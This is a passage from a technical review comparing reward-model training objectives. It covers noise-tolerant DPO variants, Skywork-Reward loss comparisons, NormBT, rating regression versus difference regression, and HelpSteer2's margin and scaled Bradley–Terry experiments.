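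The second experiment by Nishimori and colleagues involved language models but no separate reward model. As in direct preference optimization (DPO), they put the policy's own implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), into the loss and trained the policy on the pairs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct for one pass over 20,000 pairs, either from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data or from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the policy's response was more helpful than a reference response. The policy's win rates, in percent, were:

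| Data and loss | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, logistic (DPO) | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Anthropic, ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| Anthropic, sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, logistic (DPO) | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback, ramp | 61.2 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| UltraFeedback, sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss did better at every noise level, by 1 to 3 points on the Anthropic data and 3 to 6 on UltraFeedback. The logistic loss dropped only about 5 points when 40% of labels were flipped, far less than with the digits, which fits the idea that repeated passes caused much of the drop there. The standard deviations of 1 to 2 points come from sampling responses ten times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

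It isn't clear that this advantage would carry over to a reward model. In direct training, the loss acts on the policy itself, so a bounded loss limits how far a few pairs can move it. When a developer trains a separate reward model, the KL penalty in the next stage already limits the policy's movement. Other results from direct training are weaker. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), replacing DPO's logistic loss with a hinge raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.2 points, or by 1.35 points after correcting for length. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) examines the components of a ranking loss for arithmetic problems and finds no consistent benefit from either its hinge or its logistic weighting.

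### Full-size reward models

The most useful comparison for a developer is by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, who fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma-2-27B-it, with eight losses on the same data. The dataset had about 82,000 preference pairs from public sources, about half of them on maths or code. The resulting reward models scored as follows on RewardBench:

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
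|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley–Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty for near-ties | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Squared-margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
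| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that Bradley–Terry "remains the best overall", but the top five are too close to rank. With nearly 3,000 test prompts and an accuracy of 94%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. Dividing every gap by a constant, as in the temperature row, only changes the unit of reward and shouldn't affect the best possible order, yet it moved the Chat score by 1.5 points. Removing about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmark raised the average by 0.5 points, as much as the difference between Bradley–Terry and the hinge loss.

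The tempered log replaces the logarithm with a power of the predicted probability, with an exponent that depends on a parameter t. At t = 0 it is exactly the sigmoid loss. Liu and colleagues used negative values of t, which make the gradient on badly misranked pairs even smaller than it is under the sigmoid loss. The tempered log did well on Chat but fell 4 points behind on Chat Hard, as one would expect if the model learned too little from difficult pairs.

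A noise-tolerant loss had little chance to help on this data. Nearly three quarters of the pairs came from a collection in which an existing reward model had scored five responses, and the highest-scoring became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Labels made this way are consistent with one another, and the differences in quality are wide. No one seems to have run the same comparison on a model of this size with a known share of flipped labels.

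The cross-entropy row shows the per-response classifier's loss, which doesn't use the reward gap. It allows a comparison with Bradley–Terry on a fully fine-tuned model, but doesn't repeat the noise experiments by Sun and colleagues. The classifier was 21 points behind on Chat but had the highest score on Safety. This may be because a single response is often enough to judge whether a refusal is appropriate, while the losing response in a chat comparison may still be a good answer. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) found a much smaller difference with a small reward model for reasoning problems, where each label records whether a solution is correct. In that setting, the logistic loss on the gap did about as well as cross-entropy, and sometimes better.

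#### What came after Skywork-Reward

The team kept the Bradley–Terry objective for its next generation of models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They trained eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with that objective alone, on 26 million curated pairs. The best 8-billion-parameter model beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. They also tested reward models derived from Gemma-2-27B with losses modified by other groups, and all had lower average scores than the original Skywork model. They caution that this may not hold for other model families.

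They dealt with wrong labels by correcting them. In an experimental version of the 8-billion-parameter model, they added pairs that their curation had discarded, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Some of that gain may come from having more data, but the full gain is larger than any improvement over Bradley–Terry in the loss comparison.

Focal losses are still in use. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) uses a focal version of the Bradley–Terry loss, with γ between 0.5 and 0.9, and also weights pairs by strength of preference. It trains both its new architecture and the baselines with this loss, so its results compare architectures and don't show whether the focal term helps.

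### The distance between two responses

The gradient also depends on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses, and changing the loss curve doesn't remove this factor. *When Distance Distracts* analyses it for Bradley–Terry, but the hinge, focal and sigmoid losses have it too because they also subtract one reward from the other. Among RewardBench pairs with the same reward gap, gradients grew steadily with distance. Reasoning pairs had the shortest distances and the smallest gradients.

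The paper's remedy, NormBT, keeps the logistic loss and multiplies each pair's loss by μ/d, where d is that pair's distance and μ is a running average of the distance over recent pairs. The paper compares NormBT with ordinary Bradley–Terry on models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Going by the category scores, NormBT raised the RewardBench average by 1.2 to 2.3 points and reasoning accuracy by 3 to 8 points. In a test with up to 402 responses per prompt, it also selected responses that a gold reward model scored higher than those Bradley–Terry selected. On the harder RewardBench 2, only one pair of models was tested, and the score was 30.1 with Bradley–Terry and 34.2 with NormBT.

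These gains are larger than any Skywork-Reward got from changing the loss curve, although the models here are much smaller. The same experiments also tested label smoothing, which is a common way to handle noisy labels by mixing in some of the loss for the opposite label. It lowered the average score for both base models on the one dataset where the paper tried it.

NormBT only changes how much each pair counts, so the best reward gap for any single pair stays the same. Its performance depends on the running average, without which the smaller model's score fell to 67.8, compared with 72.3 for ordinary Bradley–Terry. NormBT also gives more weight to pairs of near-identical responses, which annotators are more likely to mislabel, as Nishimori and colleagues point out. The NormBT paper argues that these pairs are informative in well-curated data, but it doesn't test what happens when many of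 their labels are wrong.

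## What changes if the model is trained to predict ratings?

A loss on the reward gap, whatever its curve, needs two responses. Rating regression needs only one. An annotator gives response y a rating z, say on a scale from 0 to 4, and the loss is

$$L = \big(r(x,y) - z\big)^2$$

If three annotators rate the same response 3, 4 and 4, the loss is lowest when the model predicts their average, 3.67. The gradient is proportional to r − z, the predicted reward minus the rating, so the updates stop once the model predicts the rating. Each response therefore has a finite target, whereas under the Bradley–Terry loss a single label keeps widening the gap between the two responses' rewards.

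Many rating datasets cover several attributes, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The network then has one output per attribute, and the developer has to combine them into one reward. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, tried many sets of weights for the outputs and kept the one that matched annotators' preferences on the most pairs of responses. So a model trained only on ratings may still need some comparisons before it can rank responses.

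### The information in a rating

If the warm answer to the panicking user gets a 4 and the blunt one a 3, while a sound answer to a medical question gets a 4 and a dangerous one a 0, the ratings record gaps of 1 and 4. A choice would record one win in each case. Ratings also show whether the winning answer was good, whereas a choice between two useless answers still produces a winner. If annotators apply the same standard everywhere, a 3 means the same on every prompt, and a developer can then filter training data with one threshold. This is unsafe with Bradley–Terry scores because the free constant C(x) can differ between prompts.

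A model that scores one image at a time gives absolute scores only if its training labels are also absolute. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) calls any model that scores this way "pointwise", and recommends such models for thresholding and filtering on the grounds that their scores are absolute. But it trains them with the Bradley–Terry objective, which doesn't fix the level of the scores.

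Ratings lose fine distinctions. If annotators round to the nearest grade, responses of quality 2.6 and 3.4 both get a 3, while responses of quality 3.4 and 3.6 end up a full grade apart even though they are closer in quality. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* that annotators can often still say which of two videos is better after giving them identical scores. Averaging over several annotators restores some detail, because a response of quality 3.4 will get more 4s than one of quality 2.6, but this requires several labels per response.

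Annotators also disagree about where one grade ends and the next begins. According to *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for video, this is likely to make ratings on multi-level scales noisy, but choices between two similar videos are noisy too. One remedy is to use fewer grades. *SoliReward* cites a system that asks annotators yes-or-no questions from a checklist and gets about 89% agreement. *RLBFF* (2025) builds a yes-or-no label for helpfulness from existing annotations. A response counts as helpful if all three annotators called it mostly or perfectly helpful, and as unhelpful if all three called it slightly helpful or worse. Such labels are more reliable, but they lose most of the information about how much better one response is than another, which made ratings attractive.

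### An example with harsh raters

Suppose two prompts each have two responses, and the responses to prompt A are as good as those to prompt B. The responses to A get ratings of 4 and 3, while those to B get 2 and 1, only because B happened to draw harsher raters.

A reward model has no information about who rated each response. If it distinguishes the better response from the worse one on each prompt, it minimises squared error by predicting 3 for both better responses and 2 for both worse ones. Every prediction is then wrong by 1, and further training can't remove the error. If the model is instead trained on the difference between the two ratings for each prompt, the target is 1 on both prompts and the error is zero.

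In this version the offset does no harm to the ranking. It does harm when something else about the responses varies along with it. Suppose A calls for longer answers than B, on each prompt the shorter answer is better, and the model's only input is the number of paragraphs:

| Response | Paragraphs | Rating | Prediction, trained on ratings | Score, trained on differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 3 | 4 | 2.8 | −3 |
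| A, worse | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | −4 |
| B, better | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | −1 |
| B, worse | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | −2 |

Across all four responses, longer answers tend to have higher ratings, so regression on the ratings adds 0.6 points per paragraph and ranks both pairs in the wrong order. Regression on the rating differences within each pair subtracts 1 point per paragraph and ranks both correctly. The per-response classifier has the same weakness as regression on the ratings, because its labels also change meaning from prompt to prompt.

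However, the four ratings don't show whether B's raters were harsh or B's responses were worse. If the responses were worse, the offset reflects quality, and a developer filtering data would want to keep it. Training on differences removes it. The last column of the table ranks both of B's responses above both of A's, but that ranking is meaningless.

### When differences help

Developers who have ratings often turn them into pairs anyway. UltraFeedback's makers, for example, trained a reward model on preference pairs that they had built from GPT-4's numerical ratings. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, work out when pairing helps. They assume that the true reward has two parts,

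$$r^*(x,y) = f^*(x,y) + b^*(x)$$

where f* is a function that the reward model is able to learn and b* is a disturbance that depends only on the prompt and can take any form. Harsh raters are one possible source of b*.

They compare two losses on the same ratings. Value regression is ordinary rating regression. Value difference regression uses every pair of responses y, y′ to the same prompt, with ratings z and z′:

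$$L = \Big(\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) - \big(z-z'\big)\Big)^2$$

The disturbance cancels in z − z′. Like the Bradley–Terry loss, the loss on this difference depends only on the reward gap, but its target is the size of the rating difference. Its targets for ratings of 4 over 3 and 4 over 0 are 1 and 4, whereas Bradley–Terry would record the same win for both. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to Bradley–Terry. The cancellation does, since adding the same constant to both ratings never changes which response wins, but their calculations of the remaining error are specific to squared loss.

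#### The bounds

Let there be N_x prompts with N_a rated responses each, so N = N_x N_a ratings in total. Lee and colleagues bound the squared error of the learned reward after subtracting each prompt's average, because only differences within a prompt affect which response comes out on top. If this error is at most γ², then choosing the highest-scoring response loses at most

$$2\sqrt{C-1}\;\gamma$$

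of true reward compared with choosing the best one. C grows as the responses that a model might put on top become rarer in the data. If they make up 1% of the samples on every prompt, C is 100 and the factor in front of γ is about 20.

Suppose training picks the best model from a finite list. Leaving out constants and a factor that grows with the logarithm of the list's length, the bounds on the squared error are

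$$\text{ratings: } \varepsilon + \frac{F^2+FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \qquad\quad \text{differences: } \frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2+FR}{N}$$

Here F is the largest score that any model on the list gives, R is the largest possible rating, σ² is the variance of the rating noise, and ε is the squared error of the best model on the list in predicting the true reward. In the first version of the harsh-rater example, ε is 1. More data never reduces ε, which appears only in the bound for ratings.

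The FR term also depends on the loss. With 800 prompts and 512 responses to each, it is 512 times smaller when the model is trained on differences than when it is trained to predict ratings. The F² term stays at 1/N_x for both losses, since more responses to the same prompts give little information about new prompts.

These are upper bounds, and a large upper bound doesn't prove that a method does badly. So Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which value regression keeps picking worse responses no matter how many prompts it has, while difference regression quickly reaches zero loss of reward. The example with paragraphs works the same way.

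#### Why differencing can raise the variance

For linear reward models, which compute a weighted sum of d features, differences no longer have the better bound in every case:

$$\text{ratings: } \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon_x d}{N_x} + \frac{\varepsilon_z d}{N_x^2} + \frac{(\varepsilon_a+\sigma^2)d}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}$$

$$\text{differences: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}$$

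All the terms with an ε come from the part of the reward that the model can't fit, and they are zero when there is no disturbance. Here d_C is the number of feature directions that vary between responses to the same prompt. It is at most d, because a feature such as the prompt's topic cancels in every difference. The α's measure how much more extreme than typical a single response (α₀) or a difference between two responses (α_C) can be. Either α can be much larger than the other.

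In one of their examples, the reward is an unknown weight w times a single feature, which is 2 for a small share of responses and 1 for the rest. If the share is 1%, α₀² is about 4 and α_C² is about 50. Every rating helps value regression estimate w, because even an ordinary response has an expected rating of w. The difference between two ordinary responses is only noise, so only pairs with exactly one rare response provide information about w. The estimate from differences therefore has over 100 times the variance.

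That advantage depends on knowing the ratings' zero point. If every rating also included an unknown constant, value regression would have to estimate that constant from the same data, and would do no better than differencing in this example. So ratings are most useful when their absolute level can be trusted, which is also when they can be compared across prompts.

#### The experiments

Lee and colleagues tested the trade-off on artificial data with 200 prompts and 8 ratings for each. There were eight possible responses, and one of their features determined which were good for a given prompt. The data usually contained only one value of this feature per prompt, and the opposite value appeared with a probability that they varied. They also varied the size of the disturbance, on a scale where the typical size of the learnable reward is 1. The table gives the reward lost under value regression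 minus the reward lost under difference regression, so negative numbers favour ratings:

| Chance of the opposite value | No disturbance | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.003 | +0.016 | +0.059 | +0.198 |
| 50% | −0.000 | +0.000 | +0.000 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Without a disturbance, predicting ratings worked better, as the theory predicts, but only slightly as long as the data contained some useful comparisons. With a large disturbance, it worked much worse. At 50%, the disturbance hardly mattered because it was no longer correlated with any feature of the responses. In the top row, no prompt had responses with both values of the feature, so differencing had nothing to learn from.

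A developer doesn't usually know how large the disturbance is. Lee and colleagues also trained on a weighted mix of both losses, choosing the weight that gave the lowest error on held-out differences. Outside the top row, the mix did about as well as the better of the two methods.

They then had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and rated the responses with each of three existing reward models in turn. They trained linear models on frozen embeddings, using 800 of the prompts and between 2 and 512 rated responses per prompt, then used them to pick the best of 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, difference regression lost less reward with all three reward models' ratings. With 512, it cut the lost reward by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

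Few human datasets have close to 64 ratings per prompt. The ratings also came from reward models, so the offsets must have had causes other than a rater's mood. Offsets of this kind may be common however a reward model is trained. Two of the three were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose Bradley–Terry training leaves their level on each prompt arbitrary and so could have put value regression at a disadvantage, but the largest reduction came with the third, ArmoRM, which Ahrabian and colleagues list among the regression models. The test only measures how well a model chooses within a prompt, so value regression gets no credit for learning absolute levels.

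In the last experiment, the reward model guides a search through steps of mathematical reasoning. This experiment did use a Bradley–Terry loss, on pairs made from numerical values. With a linear model, the pairwise version solved 16 of 100 problems and the non-pairwise version solved 15. With a small neural network, they solved 13 and 10. These differences are too small to mean much.

Subtracting one rating from the other removes the raters' harshness only if the same people rate both responses. If each response has its own rater, both raters' harshness affects the difference. Raters can also differ in how much of the scale they use. If one rater gives a 5 and a 1 where another gives a 4 and a 3, the differences are 4 and 1, but both raters would choose the same response. Of these labels, only choices are unaffected by harshness and scale use.

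### Image rewards in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

Some recent systems have nevertheless moved to ratings. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao et al., 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained an image generator by reinforcement learning, using reward models trained on human scores between 1 and 5. Each reward model is a vision-language model that assigns a probability to each of the five grades, and the reward is the average of the grades weighted by those probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for grades 3, 4 and 5 give a reward of 4.1, so the reward can fall between grades even though the human scores are whole numbers.

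The team had also tried the Bradley–Terry objective. They collected a set of rated images and a set of image pairs, both aimed at aesthetic quality and texture, and fine-tuned the same kind of model on each. They then used each reward model to train the image generator. According to the report, the reward model trained on ratings led to better images with fewer artifacts, and the team adopted ratings for all its reward models of this type.

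This is weak evidence about the objective. The report supports the comparison with sample images for three prompts and gives no accuracy figures or blind votes. It also says the comparison isolates the training method because the images came from the same pool of generators, but the two datasets differed in other ways. The prompts for the rated images came from portrait photographs. Annotators who compared pairs had to put faithfulness to the prompt and freedom from distortion ahead of texture and beauty, whereas those who gave ratings scored quality and realism directly. Training with the ratings might lead to prettier images simply because those annotators paid more attention to prettiness. The final system gained 78 Elo points in a public arena for text-to-image models, but that gain reflects the whole pipeline.

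Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to labelling how good each image is on a calibrated scale. But their training procedure removes most of that information by normalising rewards within each prompt, as GRPO does, so the image generator learns only from the relative spacing of scores for the same prompt. The size of the scores matters only in an earlier step, when the team discards prompts whose best and worst images score nearly the same.

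In a better-controlled study of video, Liu and colleagues got the opposite result. The same annotators rated videos from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. With a 2-billion-parameter model, Bradley–Terry was more accurate than rating regression at every dataset size. On the team's own benchmark, excluding ties, it got 72.6% of pairs right overall, compared with 70.2% for regression. On an older benchmark the two were nearly equal, at 71.2% and 71.1%. The test labels were pairwise choices, which may favour a model trained on choices. The team also didn't train a video generator with each reward model, as Xu and colleagues did with images. HelpSteer2-Preference provides a similar test for text, adding comparisons to responses that already had ratings.

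### The case for cardinal feedback

Some researchers argue for collecting cardinal feedback, meaning numbers whose differences have a definite size, instead of choices, which are ordinal feedback and give only an order.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that learns only from choices can always select the model a developer would prefer. As in the example with three answering styles, the order of the answers to each prompt doesn't show how much an improvement on one prompt is worth compared with an improvement on another.

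The same problem arises between people. Suppose two users each value response a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, while a third values a at 0 and b at 1. Two of the three choose a, although b has the higher total, 2.0 against 1.2. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that with access to such values, a developer could compute the total for each response. With comparisons alone, the developer can't identify the best response exactly and can at most limit the loss, which social choice theorists call distortion.

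These arguments don't by themselves justify training on ratings. Whitfill and Slocum object that grades on a 1-to-5 scale aren't cardinal, since the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. Squared error treats the two steps as equal. The scale also has a minimum, so a response with a fatal error can score at most a few points below a dull one. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt never changes which model is best. To make the right trade-offs, a developer therefore needs differences in reward that are comparable between prompts, but doesn't need absolute levels.

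Whitfill and Slocum's labels are the amounts that annotators said they would pay for the better response. The loss is the squared error between the amount and the reward gap, as in value difference regression, except that people supply the difference directly. Naming an amount took annotators 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. To put annotators on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts. That keeps someone with a large imaginary budget from dominating, but it assumes that everyone cares equally strongly on average, which can't be confirmed with this kind of data. The amounts are also hypothetical, because annotators didn't actually pay them.

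They tested the idea on policies trained directly on the labels, comparing ordinary DPO with a version that fits the amounts. In a small test, annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts. The version with amounts favoured the model they preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the version with amounts reached a 50% higher average reward, but the labels there were exact reward gaps with no human noise.

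With real labels and a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller. On held-out pairs, both versions favoured the better response about equally often, 51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without. When each pair was weighted by what annotators would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed only in style, DPO did better, 67% to 56%. These results are roughly what one would hope for from labels that show which differences matter. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, so both models still lost nearly every comparison.

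## Which does better on the same responses, ratings or comparisons?

In 2024, the top models on the RewardBench leaderboard included ArmoRM and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which were trained on ratings, and Skywork-Reward, which was trained on comparisons. Their scores don't show which kind of training is better, because the prompts, responses and annotators behind their training data also differed.

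*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much the data can matter by comparing its best reward model with Skywork-Reward's 27-billion-parameter model on the Chat Hard category. The two models scored within about 2 points of each other on the pairs that humans labeled, but Skywork-Reward was 11 to 19 points ahead on the pairs that GPT-4 labeled, perhaps because its training data also contained GPT-4's judgments.

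Turning ratings into pairs doesn't solve the problem. Pairs with equal ratings have no winner, and people who grade responses one at a time aren't trying to separate two good ones. In early experiments by Wang and colleagues, Bradley–Terry models trained on such pairs did comparatively badly. Noisy labels are also a problem. Llama-3-70B reward models trained on three older public datasets scored at most 60% on Chat Hard, where guessing gives 50%, and at that level any two objectives will look much the same. A fair test therefore needs clean ratings and clean comparisons of the same responses.

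### Two sets of labels for the same pairs

HelpSteer2 is an NVIDIA dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Three to five annotators judged each pair, first rating both responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. "Slightly better" meant a minor difference in clarity or format, while "much better" covered cases such as a correct answer against a wrong one. This gives a six-step scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Annotators could avoid choosing only by declaring both responses invalid.

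To combine the labels for each pair, the team averaged the three that were closest together and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs where these three were more than two steps apart, and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, partly because the procedure keeps the labels that agree most.

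The choices and the ratings mostly agree. The correlation between preference strength and difference in helpfulness is 0.90, which is unsurprising because the same person had just rated both responses. They differ mostly on close pairs. About 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, and in nearly half of these the annotators still consistently preferred one response. So about 12% of all pairs have a winner only by the choices, and another 7% only by the ratings. Some of the preferences between equally rated responses may reflect length, because the guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter answer when everything else was equal.

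The two training sets match less closely than the design suggests. The regression models trained for two epochs on all of HelpSteer2, up to 20,000 rated responses. The Bradley–Terry models trained on 6,766 pairs, or about 13,500 responses, for only one epoch because a second made them overfit. The ratings may also be unusually good for ranking, because the same annotators rated both responses in a pair, so their harshness cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other.

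### Margin and scaled Bradley–Terry

The plain Bradley–Terry loss ignores strength of preference. Wang and colleagues tested two losses that use it. Write Δ for the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and m for the strength, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

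The margin loss comes from Meta's work on Llama 2, and the scaled loss is new in this paper. Suppose annotators marked the warm answer to the panicking user as much better than the blunt one, so m = 3, and the reward model scores the warm answer 1 point higher. The plain loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313. The margin loss is −log σ(1 − 3) = 2.127, which equals the plain loss if the model had scored the warm answer 2 points lower. The scaled loss is three times the plain loss, or 0.940.

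The next table adds the gradient weight, which determines how strongly a training step widens the gap.

| Gap | Strength | Plain: loss | Margin: loss | Scaled: loss | Plain: weight | Margin: weight | Scaled: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
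| −3 | 1 | 3.049 | 4.018 | 3.049 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The margin loss and the scaled loss use preference strength differently. Under the margin loss, no pair can have a weight above 1, so a badly misranked pair counts about the same whether the preference was slight or strong. The margin adds weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but by too small a gap. The scaled loss triples the weight of every strong preference, which is equivalent to including the pair in the dataset three times.

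The scaled and margin losses are also lowest at different reward gaps. If 73 of 100 annotators choose response a and all 100 report the same strength of preference, the scaled loss is lowest at a gap of 1.0, the same as the plain loss. The margin loss is lowest at 1.6 if that strength is 1 and at 3.5 if it is 3. Scaling changes the best gap only when the two groups of annotators differ in strength. If the 73 say "much better" and the 27 say "slightly better", the scaled loss is lowest at 2.1 instead of 1.0.

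Wang and colleagues argue that a loss as high as 2.127 on a correctly ranked pair may push the model away from correct predictions. The pair's own gradient can't do this, since it still widens the gap in the right direction, but the network could distort other rewards to reach gaps larger than a correct ranking needs. Their other argument seems stronger. Annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, so a loss that gives strong preferences more weight should be less affected by mislabelled pairs.

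### The scores

All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One regression model predicted all five ratings and another only helpfulness. Their RewardBench scores were:

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five ratings | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
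| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Bradley–Terry, trained only on which response was preferred, finished 1.5 points behind regression. Scaling the loss by the strength of each preference closed most of that gap on the same pairs. Nearly all the improvement came from Chat Hard and Safety. On Reasoning, plain Bradley–Terry had the best score of the five, perhaps because a solution is usually either right or wrong, so preference strength adds little.

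Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data and the style of training don't matter much, as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations. A rough count makes this plausible. A choice of the better response carries at most 1 bit of information, a label on the six-step scale at most 2.6 bits, and two ratings from 0 to 4 at most 4.6 bits. Some of the information in the ratings is about how good both responses are, which RewardBench doesn't test.

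The margin model doesn't fit this conclusion well, because its loss also uses preference strength and it did no better than plain Bradley–Terry. The regression model with five ratings also scored lower than the model with one, even though it had more information. How the loss uses the information evidently matters too.

The team also fine-tuned the same language model to read both responses together and write which was better. Training it on only the verdict gave 90.0, and adding the annotators' written reasons gave 88.1. Both results are lower than those of every model that scores responses separately, so giving up separate scores reduced performance more than choosing the wrong kind of label.

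### Ratings first, then comparisons

Since the ratings and the choices disagree on some pairs, a reward model might benefit from both. Wang and colleagues took the helpfulness regression model, which scored 93.0, and continued training it on the choices. They also tried the reverse order, and a version in which the second stage used pairs made from the ratings:

| First stage | Second stage | RewardBench |
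|---|---|---|
| Regression | Plain Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression | Margin Bradley–Terry | 93.0 |
| Regression | Scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| Regression | Scaled Bradley–Terry, then weight extrapolation | 94.1 |
| Regression | Scaled Bradley–Terry on pairs made from ratings | 92.9 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | Regression | 92.2 |

Starting from the regression model raised the score of scaled Bradley–Terry from 92.7 to 93.7. This gain comes from both the information in the ratings and a longer warm-up. The regression stage supplied a working final layer, which the Bradley–Terry model would otherwise have had to train from a random start in only about 53 updates.

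Adding the choices to the regression model raised its score by 0.7 points. The fifth row has the same first stage and loss as the third, but its second stage repeats information the model has already seen, and the score doesn't improve on 93.0. So the gain comes from the information annotators added when they chose, and a second round of training with a pairwise loss isn't enough to produce it. The two sets of pairs also include slightly different prompts, because one excludes equal ratings and the other excludes divided choices.

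Weight extrapolation uses no further labels. It multiplies the change in weights from the regression model to the final model by 1.52. The team found this factor by trying nearly 30 values, so some of the extra 0.4 points is probably luck.

The reverse order, Bradley–Terry training followed by regression, did worse than regression alone, but this test is less informative than it looks. Bradley–Terry training depends only on the differences between rewards, so it doesn't fix their overall level. The best model's rewards for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was about as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one. If such a model is then trained to predict helpfulness ratings, a response with a score of −15 and a rating of 3 starts with a squared error of 324. The first updates then move the scores toward the range of the ratings and may damage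 the ranking. Shifting and rescaling the rewards first would have removed this problem, but the paper doesn't report any such attempt.

The same drift happened when the stages ran in the successful order. The regression model's predictions lay roughly between 0 and 4, and the second stage moved them far outside that range. Two-stage training therefore improves the ranking but loses the absolute scale, so Wang and colleagues recommend the regression model for filtering training data with a threshold.

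### Differences of a few tenths

The regression model beat scaled Bradley–Terry by 0.3 points on RewardBench, where chance alone gives a score a standard error of about half a point. This error is slightly larger than 2,985 test pairs would suggest, because Chat Hard, with about 450 pairs, has the same weight as Reasoning, with about 1,400. Both models are scored on the same pairs, which cancels some of the error, but a difference of 0.3 is still indistinguishable from zero. The 1.2-point gap between plain and scaled Bradley–Terry is more convincing, though the scaled model leads on Chat Hard by only about 15 pairs.

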